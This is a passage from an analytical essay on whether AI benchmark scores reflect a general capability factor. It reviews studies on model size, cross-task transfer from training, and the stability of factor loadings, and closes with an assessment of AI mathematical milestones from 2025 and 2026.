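A more direct test would be to find an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen and check whether it correlates with the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make the correlation look weaker than it is. The picture puzzles that barely correlated with models' other scores are the sort of result we would expect if the general component were contingent,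 but only ten models took them.

Models could keep improving at nearly everything whether or not the common factor reflects a common ability. If it doesn't, developers would have to invest in each improvement separately, so success on one task would mainly show what the model's developer had invested in.

### Whether model size explains the factor

Larger language models tend to do better on most tasks, so the general factor could be measuring size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. He used their scores on 19 varied tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between the tasks was 0.64.

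Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each task's scores from the number of parameters, and correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average fell to 0.48. Some simple arithmetic shows why it didn't fall further. If size explains a share $R$ of the variance in every task, the correlation that remains is about

$$\frac{0.64 - R}{1 - R}$$

With $R$ at 0.30, this gives a correlation of 0.49. Size would have to explain 64 percent of the variance in each task to remove the correlation, but in Kearns's data it explained between 12 and 52 percent. So among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others, perhaps because they had better training data.

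He also compared several factor models. In an ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared and correlated with size. He then proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities, which in turn influence scores through an S-shaped curve. In this model, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent. Kearns concludes that the original general factor was an illusion produced by size.

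His own results give good reason to doubt this. Another version used the S-shaped curve but left out size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent. The split therefore seems to come from changing the scale of the scores, not from controlling for size. These models also allow the factors to correlate, so a general ability could still influence both.

Kearns also held out one task at a time and predicted how the best fifth of models would score on it. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from a single task. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because it shows that scores on other tasks help predict performance in ways that the number of parameters doesn't.

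It is also unclear whether the effect of size should be removed at all. Cars with bigger engines tend to accelerate faster and climb hills better. Acceleration and hill climbing are less correlated among cars with the same size of engine, but engine power still contributes to both. If extra parameters give a model an ability that it uses for everything, controlling for size removes part of the variation in that ability.

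On the other hand, extra parameters might just give a model room for more separate skills. Size would then raise scores across tasks without a common ability. Kearns's data fit both explanations, and he makes no causal claim. Controlling for release date raises the same problem, since newer models may have better general abilities or just more kinds of training.

An observer who wants to predict a model's performance often doesn't need to control for size. Developers don't always disclose how large their models are, and when they don't, a high score is partly evidence that the model is large and so likely to do well on other tasks. If the observer already knows the size, a correlation that controls for it, like 0.48, is more appropriate than 0.64.

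### Training on one task and testing others

Experiments can help show whether a common factor reflects a common ability, which correlations alone can't do. Researchers train a copy of a model on one kind of task, then test both the copy and the original on other kinds. If the copy does better, the gain is called transfer. Size and earlier training can't explain the gain, because they are the same for both versions.

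There are two main ways to train the copy. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved in other areas. In a controlled experiment, they then trained copies of the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer.

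| Benchmark | What it tests | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
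| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning also raised every other score in the table, while imitation raised the science and planning scores but lowered the rest. This looks like good evidence that mathematics shares abilities with many other tasks, at least when a model learns it by reinforcement.

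Some of these changes, however, probably have little to do with ability. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The imitating model's score of 2.3 suggests that it was no longer answering in the required form. Gains can mislead in the same way. Planning scores rose sharply under both methods, perhaps because the original model often failed to give a usable answer. Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 20.8 points across the four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine, but by 9.5 points when the planning test is excluded.

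### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Later experiments have made the difference between the two methods look much less fundamental. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one pass through the worked solutions and got a result similar to Huan and colleagues'. They then extended the training to eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, which would have suggested that imitation doesn't transfer if the experiment had stopped there, but they later rose above the original model's. For Qwen3-14B-Base, programming went from 37.5 to 55.1 percent and graduate-level science from 44.1 to 63.3.

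They also trained the model on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7 to 41.7 percent, and its science score from 44.1 to 53.0, though it became slightly worse at following instructions. The solutions included long passages of trial, error and checking, and the model seems to have learned this approach as well as the arithmetic. Training it on mathematics solutions with the long reasoning removed raised its AIME score to only 17.0 percent.

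Weaker models gained little from the same material, and sometimes got worse. They tended to copy the length of the reasoning without reasoning any better. The training also had a downside for strong models, which became more likely to produce harmful content.

The amount of training material also matters. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually involves several attempts at each problem, while a model trained by imitation may see only one solution. In their experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a smaller model's average on general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one solution per problem did less well, but when both methods used about 138,000 solutions in total, imitation transferred as well as reinforcement learning. Even solutions with wrong answers helped, perhaps because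 many of their steps were right.

Hou and colleagues found that the larger sets included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and that the model later used these on other kinds of question. Their averages need some caution because the original model scored 9.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give on a test with up to ten options per question. Part of the later gain may again come from learning how to answer.

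Reinforcement learning still does better in some experiments. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find examples that disprove false mathematical statements and tested it on school arithmetic. The model scored 83 percent before training, 82 percent after imitation and 88 percent after reinforcement learning. Developers often use both methods in sequence. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which this sequence worked best once bugs in the training software were fixed. The training method alone is therefore a poor guide to how far an improvement will spread.

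### How far the gains spread

Similarity between tasks is a better guide. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with their earlier versions. On average, the training raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the areas it covered and lowered it by 3.19 points elsewhere. Mathematics and coding helped each other, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained three copies of one small model on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

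Games and puzzles are a harder test because they look nothing like an exam. *REASONING GYM* (2025) introduced a large collection of automatically generated reasoning problems. Training a model on its games improved algebra by 21.8 percent, although the model remained poor at the games. The model seems unlikely to have transferred a skill it had barely learned, so a more basic change, such as answering more carefully, may explain the gain.

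Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *GlyphBench* because they compared training on games with other kinds of training. They trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 coding problems, then tested each copy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym.

| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
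| None | 56.0% |
| Coding | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The model clearly learned something useful outside the games, since it improved even on the Reasoning Gym problems that aren't games. But its score on mathematics competitions hardly changed, from 78.6 to 78.4 percent, and its ability to fix software bugs didn't clearly change. If games had raised a single ability used in every task, those scores should have improved too.

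In another experiment, training on puzzles improved a model's mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model on four kinds of logic puzzle and gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The original model solved 16 percent of them at least once. The share rose to 23 percent after imitation and 29 percent after reinforcement learning. A version of reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions reached 36 percent.

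They also counted the types of steps in the model's reasoning. Before training, it checked its work about once in every ten mathematics solutions. After imitating puzzle solutions, it did so about four times per solution, and it also began to abandon approaches that weren't working. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced longer chains of calculation and checking but made the model change approach much less often, and the bonus corrected this.

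This is very close to what Thomson's theory would predict. Puzzles and mathematics both use smaller skills such as checking and backtracking, and a model that learns these from one can use them in the other. It still needs some mathematical knowledge, which this model had learned earlier. The puzzle solutions also came from a more capable reasoning model, which may have passed on habits it had learned from mathematics.

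Training on a wider range of tasks usually helps. *Stratagem* (2026) found that, on six of nine benchmarks, training on several games gave better results than training on any single game. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), one model's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15 to 45 percent after it learned from records of a program searching for good moves, but the benefits depended on the model.

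Narrow training can also make a model worse at other tasks. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one category of visual task and tested them on others. Training on geometry produced the smallest total gains and lowered some scores. The worst losses occurred when a model learned a strategy that worked in training and kept using it on tasks where it was wrong.

### What transfer adds to a loading

With the loadings in the earlier invented table, a model one standard deviation better at mathematics should be about 0.72 standard deviations better at coding. If a developer achieves that gain in mathematics through extra training in mathematics alone, we can't tell from the loadings whether the prediction still applies, because they come from models whose developers were improving many things at once.

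If experiments show that this kind of training raises coding scores by 0.6 standard deviations, the prediction is nearly right for the new model. If it raises them by only 0.1, observers should expect almost no improvement in coding. The loadings would still be useful for ordinary models, whose developers work on both skills.

A successful experiment also gives some reason to expect gains on tasks nobody has trained for, provided they resemble the tasks that improved. It doesn't prove that a single ability exists, since overlapping small skills can also produce transfer. Improving a single ability should improve every task that depends on it, roughly in proportion to the tasks' loadings. In most of these experiments, the gains were larger for related tasks and small or negative for distant ones, which fits overlapping skills better than a single ability.

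A failed experiment is harder to interpret. The training may have been too short, as Ren and colleagues showed, or the model may have forgotten how to format its answers. The model may also have learned only tricks specific to the training task, without improving any ability the two tasks share. Several failures, with different methods and enough training, would be much better evidence that two tasks need separate abilities.

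Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, already trained on huge amounts of text. The results therefore show how a little extra training on one task affects others in a model that already has broad knowledge, and reveal less about where that knowledge came from. The strongest models may also transfer more from one task to another, as the more capable models did in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

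## Whether the factor structure is stable enough to rely on

Researchers estimate a task's loading from systems that have already attempted it. Observers want to apply that loading to a new system, and often to predict performance on tasks that weren't in the analysis. For this to work, the loading should stay similar when researchers test other systems, change the other tasks in the analysis, or repeat the analysis a year later.

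### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call this kind of stability measurement invariance. A test has it across two groups if people with the same underlying ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. For a score that rises in a straight line with the general factor, we can write

$$z = \tau + \lambda g + e$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope, $\tau$ is the average score when $g$ is 0, and $e$ is everything else. Invariance requires the same $\lambda$ and the same $\tau$ in both groups. An arithmetic test written in English fails this requirement if children who are still learning English score ten points lower than native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic.

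Unlike the slope, the loading depends on how much the general factor varies in the group. If it varies $s$ times as much in a new group and nothing else changes, a loading of $L$ becomes

$$L' = \frac{Ls}{\sqrt{L^2s^2 + 1 - L^2}}$$

When $s$ is 0.5, this gives the drop from 0.9 to 0.72 mentioned earlier. A loading can therefore change even though the test still measures the same thing, and observers can correct for this kind of change. If the slope itself has changed, they need new data.

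### What one chess engine does to a correlation

Suppose five language models score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 at chess, and each gets the same score on everything else as it does at chess. The correlation between chess and everything else is 1. Adding a chess engine that scores 4 at chess and −2 elsewhere lowers the correlation to 0.19.

Among the language models, a chess score still predicts the other scores perfectly, while for the engine it predicts nothing, so the new correlation doesn't describe either kind of system. Someone who used all six systems to interpret a chess score of 2 would expect a score of about −0.1 on the other tasks, when a language model with that chess score would still score 2 on them.

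The engine also distorts correlations between tasks unrelated to chess. If the five models' scores in mathematics and translation are uncorrelated, adding an engine that scores −2 on both raises the correlation to 0.25.

Measurement invariance clearly fails here, because a language model and an engine can both score −2 on the other tasks and still be six points apart at chess. The observer should analyse the two kinds of system separately. The need for this is easy to see with a chess engine, but harder to notice when a table of language models contains two groups whose abilities are related in different ways.

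### Failures that are harder to see

For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which three language models took a personality questionnaire written for people. The models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, and the five traits that organise people's answers did not appear in theirs. Their answers still scored well on a common check of whether answers are consistent with each other. Someone who saw only the final scores and that check could have thought the questionnaire worked.

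Translation can cause a similar problem on tests of ability. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 language models on the same questions in several languages. They estimated each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. For a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for difficulty but only about 0.10 for discrimination. So a question that discriminated well in English often didn't in Thai or Swahili.

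Noise doesn't seem to explain the instability across languages. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and repeated the analysis, the halves agreed well within each language. They traced much of the instability to questions that became unusually hard or easy in translation, an effect psychologists call differential item functioning. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more consistent across languages.

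A benchmark's total score averages over many questions, so its loading can remain fairly stable even when the discrimination of individual questions does not. A milestone such as proving one famous theorem usually lacks this averaging, because it is much more like a single question than a benchmark.

### The human standard

For people, the evidence for a stable general factor is very strong. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) used results from 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart. Each had taken three sets of tests designed by different psychologists. The 42 tests ranged from vocabulary and mental arithmetic to rotating shapes and remembering pictures, and no task appeared in more than one set. The researchers fitted a general factor to each set, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

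Some agreement was inevitable, because if every test correlates at 0.41 with every other, the average that Erceg and colleagues found, the total scores on two sets of 14 tests will correlate at 0.91. But the factor correlations exclude the part of each score specific to one test, so they can show whether the sets measure different things. If tests correlated at 0.41 within a set but only 0.30 between sets, the general factors would correlate at about 0.73.

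The loadings of individual tests are less stable than the factor. Johnson and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which Robert Thorndike inserted 17 tests into each of six sets. The tests' loadings in one set correlated with their loadings in another at between 0.52 and 0.94, with a median of 0.83. These correlations are still good, but someone interpreting a milestone relies on the loading of one task, so Thorndike's figures are a more relevant standard than the stability of the factor.

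A test's reputation is also an unreliable guide to its loading. In this sample, three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles mentioned earlier, had a loading of 0.67. Many people believe the matrices have the highest loading of any common test. The researchers had presented the puzzles in a slightly unusual way, which may have lowered their loading.

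### How well AI indices agree

The closest comparison in AI is between capability indices built from different benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fitted a single scale to its own collection of results and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 74 models. If both scales follow a bell curve, they would put about 82 percent of pairs of models in the same order. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) made a similar comparison with another index and found a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions, which on the same assumption would mean about 93 percent of pairs are in the same order.

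These figures look worse than the human ones partly because they include measurement error, which Johnson and colleagues' method removes. But the spread of release dates raises them, just as it raised Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks. Agreement is probably lower among the best models of a single month, as the reshuffling at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard suggests.

### The rise and fall of *G*

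People's abilities change slowly from one generation to the next. Kearns points out that the population of language models is much more volatile and competitive, which makes stable factors harder to find. Krakauer tried to measure how the general factor had changed, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. He reports having scores for 42 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, although his count of 246 out of 546 gives 45 percent.

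His main analysis uses the models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, the coding test HumanEval, and GPQA Diamond. To see how much of the first component came from newer models being better at everything, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. He also analysed separate groups of models released around the same time.

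| Models | Number of models | Benchmarks | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the release-date trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The drop from 90 to 77 percent in the first two rows shows that progress over time made the common factor among these models look stronger. But progress doesn't fully explain the factor, because models that were unusually good at one benchmark for their release date still tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.71.

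Krakauer interprets the last three rows as the "fall" of *G*. In his account, developers followed the same recipe until early 2024, training ever larger models on more data, so all abilities rose together. They then began to specialise, using new model designs, long reasoning before answering, and outside tools. This explanation is plausible, but the data give it little support.

With five benchmarks, first components that explain 92 and 77 percent of the variance correspond to average correlations between benchmarks of about 0.90 and 0.71. In a sample of seven models, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.46 to 0.99, and for 0.71 it runs from −0.09 to 0.95. Averaging the ten correlations reduces this uncertainty only somewhat, because all ten come from the same seven models.

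The benchmarks may also have measured the same ability in both groups. If the general factor varied only about half as much in the second group, the average correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.71 even if the slopes stayed the same. That could easily have happened, because the second group covers six months instead of thirteen, and its average score had risen from 59 to 80 percent, leaving less room for scores to differ.

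The last group has only four models, too few for parallel analysis. Krakauer reports an eigenvalue of 1.88 for its second component, but the eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks add up to 4, and the first component accounts for 64 percent of that, which leaves only 1.44 for all the others. In the seven analyses he could test, the first component always passed parallel analysis and the second never did. He accepts that the evidence for a second dimension is only suggestive until there is more data.

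Another of his findings is that the number of effective dimensions rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. He calculates this number from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if one component captures all the variance and 5 if five components share it equally. The published eigenvalues for the 19 models are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which give 1.2. For the value to be 1.9, the first component could capture at most about 71 percent of the variance, but it captures 90 percent. The paper's discussion section also gives 1.23 for these models, so the reported rise to 1.9 is probably a mistake.

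### A turn of 6.4 degrees

The weights of the first component form a vector with one coordinate per benchmark. Krakauer added models in order of release and measured how far the vector turned each time. Most models turned it by 1 to 3 degrees, but DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. He calls this the "Great Rotation" and thinks it may reflect a change in what general intelligence means for these models.

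A turn of this size makes almost no practical difference. If all five weights started at 0.447, it could raise any one of them to at most 0.54. With Krakauer's eigenvalues, the models' scores on the old and new components would correlate at more than 0.999. His own check also points to the influence of a single model, since removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set turns the component by 5.6 degrees and removing GPT-4 turns it by 3.4 degrees.

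He also argues that abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor. When he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. But the method automatically produces an average of about −0.25 here, because with five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, each model's remaining scores must add up to almost zero.

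HumanEval is better evidence that a loading can change. In the analysis of five benchmarks and 19 models, its loading was about 0.95. When Krakauer added a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had complete scores, and HumanEval's loading fell to about 0.4. The harder test is newer, so most of the nine were probably recent models that scored close to the maximum on HumanEval. Anyone who relied on the old loading would have greatly overestimated how much they could infer about those models from a good HumanEval score.

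### Adding people to the scale

A single scale fits even less well when it includes people. Skilled adults answering questions outside their own field score about 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance, while science and engineering graduates score 98 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Many language models have instead scored higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI-1.

On a single scale, whoever has more capability must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. If a model beats a person on GPQA Diamond but the person beats the model on the puzzles, the scale would have to place each above the other, which is impossible whatever difficulties or slopes are chosen. The conflict is smaller for the newest models, since the best ones now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

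In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the single scale of Ho and colleagues to four. Each model or group of people has four skills, $s_1$ to $s_4$, and each benchmark gives them different weights:

$$\text{expected score} = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-(a_1s_1 + a_2s_2 + a_3s_3 + a_4s_4 - b)}}$$

Here $c$ is the score from guessing, $b$ is the difficulty, and the weights $a_1$ to $a_4$ are all positive. The lab named the four skills after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

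Only 6 percent of the table contained scores, about six per model or human group, which was too few to determine the skills. Several sets of skills can fit the same scores. For example, if one benchmark measures mathematics and another measures reading, a statistician could instead define the second skill as reading minus half of mathematics. The reading benchmark would then depend on both skills, but every prediction would stay the same.

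When the lab fitted the statistical model without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of skills. The runs still gave different results when the lab required experts to be at least as good as non-experts at everything. They converged on one set only after the lab also assumed that each new AI model in a family, such as GPT or Claude Opus, would probably improve on the one before.

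Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six. In those six, AI models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence, but in these four they had not. Both versions fitted the scores equally well, but their forecasts of when AI would overtake various human groups differed by months or years.

The four skills predict scores much better than a single one. The lab left out scores one at a time and measured how much probability each version gave to the true value. On a logarithmic scale, the four-skill version scored about 1,000 units higher, with a standard error of 33, and the assumptions about ordering accounted for only about 100 of those units. So there is good evidence that one number is not enough to describe a table of scores that includes people, but weaker evidence that these are the right four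 skills.

Because the lab left out one score at a time, its statistical model was usually fitted to other scores from the same AI system. This is a good test of filling gaps in a table, but it doesn't show whether the four skills will still describe next year's systems. Recent systems' positions on the legacy skill come almost entirely from the lab's assumptions, because nobody had run the main benchmarks for that skill on a system released after mid-2024.

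### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

A better check of stability is to test a factor on systems that were not used to estimate it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made an important early attempt in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores for 77 models that had been trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The first principal component captured nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97 percent.

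They used 47 weaker models to learn how these components related to other tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and then predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. The predictions were accurate, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, and much more accurate than predictions based on the amount of computing used in training. Some researchers had thought that the ability to do such tasks appeared suddenly and unpredictably as models grew.

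Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since. The predictions again worked well, which is strong evidence that the factor was stable over a few months among models built in similar ways. Their test on agentic tasks was much smaller. They predicted scores for only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, and only GPT-4 on another.

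Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, added ranges to such predictions. They analysed 285 models on 12 benchmarks and found that four skills were enough: mathematics, following instructions, common sense, and logical and linguistic reasoning. In their method, a model's skills depend on its family, number of parameters and amount of training text.

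They withheld the larger members of several families, such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and predicted their scores using smaller members. Nearly all the true scores fell inside the 95 percent prediction intervals. However, the intervals were wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and an interval that runs from a poor score to a good one will usually contain the true score without narrowing it down much.

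Their estimates also suggest why the relationship between tasks can change. A given proportional increase in training text improved mathematics about twice as much as common sense, while the same increase in parameters improved common sense roughly twice as much as mathematics. If developers switch from building larger models to training them on more text, mathematics will improve faster than common sense, and forecasts based on loadings estimated before the switch could be wrong.

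### Predicting new models

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 newer models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores in turn and predicted them from the rest. Two factors gave the best predictions, with a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, and adding more made the predictions worse.

The first factor tracked general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it in the actual scores. The second factor separated kinds of task, with long documents and coding towards one end and competition mathematics and online research towards the other.

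Zeng and Papailiopoulos then took 27 models released between early and late 2025 and predicted each model's scores using only earlier models and a few of its own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The improvement is partly automatic, because they count each known score as a perfect prediction. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, 40 percent of its predictions are counted as perfect.

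The figure for one known score best matches the situation of someone reading about a milestone. With an error of about 9 points, a reader can tell a very strong model from a weak one but can't tell the leading models apart. A milestone may be even less informative, because these known scores came from ordinary benchmarks that already had scores from many earlier models.

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from a comparison of 44 newer systems in Epoch AI's table. Scores on other benchmarks put 83 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

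The same researchers predicted scores from two general factors, then reduced the squared error by 42 percent by adding a language model's estimate of how each system would do. The estimate drew on facts about particular systems and benchmarks, such as what a developer was good at, that the two factors didn't include. An observer who knows such facts should therefore use them along with the loading.

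### When to use an old loading

The evidence supports using a loading when the new system and the tasks to be predicted resemble those in the original analysis, and no more than about a year has passed. For example, a strong GPQA Diamond score from a new language model is a good reason to expect strong results on other written science and coding tests. It is a much weaker reason to expect success on tasks with pictures or on a months-long project, and it provides almost no information about how well a robot will perform.

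Several signs should stop an observer from relying on an old loading:

- **The best systems now score close to zero or close to the maximum.** Their scores no longer show much about how they differ, as probably happened with HumanEval.
- **Developers have begun training for the task.** Scores can then rise without the gains elsewhere that used to accompany them.
- **The new system works differently.** It may use tools, reason for much longer, or combine a language model with a specialised program.
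- **One model or one developer has a large effect on the result.** Researchers can check this by leaving each out in turn.
- **Different assumptions about missing scores give different answers.** The loading then depends partly on the assumptions.

The new system's other scores can also help check whether the old loadings apply to it. Suppose those scores imply a general factor very close to 2, and a benchmark has a loading of 0.8. The system's expected score on that benchmark is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a score of 0.2 or lower should happen only about 1% of the time. One such score could be bad luck or a formatting problem, but several would suggest that the old loadings don't apply.

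A loading can still be useful after a warning sign. Suppose a task used to have a loading of 0.9, and an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it has fallen to 0.3. For a system that scores 2, the old loading gives an expected general factor of 1.8 and the lower one gives 0.6. The average, weighted by probability, is about 1.4. The observer can then improve that estimate by testing the system on a few other tasks, preferably ones that its developers didn't choose.

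## A worked assessment: the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition for school pupils. Sixteen months later, an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

| Date | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experimental language models from OpenAI and Google |
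| May 2026 | A counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | An internal OpenAI model |
| October 2026 | Results on 372 open problems | An internal OpenAI model |
| November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic |

Paul Erdős posed the unit distance conjecture in 1946, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

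These results leave little doubt that AI can do research mathematics, but their implications for other work are much less clear. An observer might want to test whether a system behind such results could also do most of the open-ended work that a competent professional does at a computer, such as planning a product launch or editing a film.

### Why the 2025 Olympiad taught little

Scientific American reports that, like the students, OpenAI's system worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. Three former medallists graded its proofs. It solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, and only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. Google's system solved the same five problems.

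Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the Olympiad problems gave the systems almost no chance to show anything new. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems from about 5 for the easiest to 50 for those he considers brutal. The systems solved the five problems he rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, but not the sixth, which he rated 50.

AI systems could already solve problems like the first five. In May 2025 Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the 25-rated Olympiad problem when MathArena took the best of four attempts. The sixth problem was much harder than anything an AI system had solved.

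As an invented example, suppose the chance of solving a problem follows the S-shaped curve from item response theory, with a slope of 0.3 per rating point. An older system has an even chance of solving a problem rated 30, and a newer system has an even chance of solving one rated 40.

| Problem's rating | Older system solves it | Newer system solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 15 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
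| 20 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 25 | 81.8% | 98.9% |
| 35 | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 4.7% |

The older system would solve the five easier problems and fail the sixth with probability 0.76, and the newer system with probability 0.94. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the gold-level score is very weak evidence of which system produced it. If the sixth problem had been rated 35, the ratio would have been 5.8 for solving all six and 0.29 for missing only the sixth.

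The score also did not distinguish general systems from specialised ones. The AI company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a model that writes formal proofs, which a computer can check. A year earlier, DeepMind's specialised AlphaProof had solved four of that year's six problems, including one rated 40.

The problem that people found easiest exposed a weakness in the language models. It involved covering a triangle of points with lines, and a student can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen explains this in one sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI thinks the models lack spatial intuition, which fits language models' poor scores on picture puzzles.

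Epoch AI saw real progress in reliability. Each of the two systems could submit only one answer per problem, and neither left a logical gap in its proofs of the five problems it solved. The proofs were in ordinary language, so the systems couldn't rely on a program to check them. The results are therefore some evidence about performance on other work where experts can recognise a good answer but a program can't.

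### Harder problems

The results of 2026 were far harder. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* presents the unit distance result as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

OpenAI's October release included 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, according to Leech and colleagues. One of the results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros still in question have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal ½. OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region near 1, which narrows as the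 imaginary part grows.

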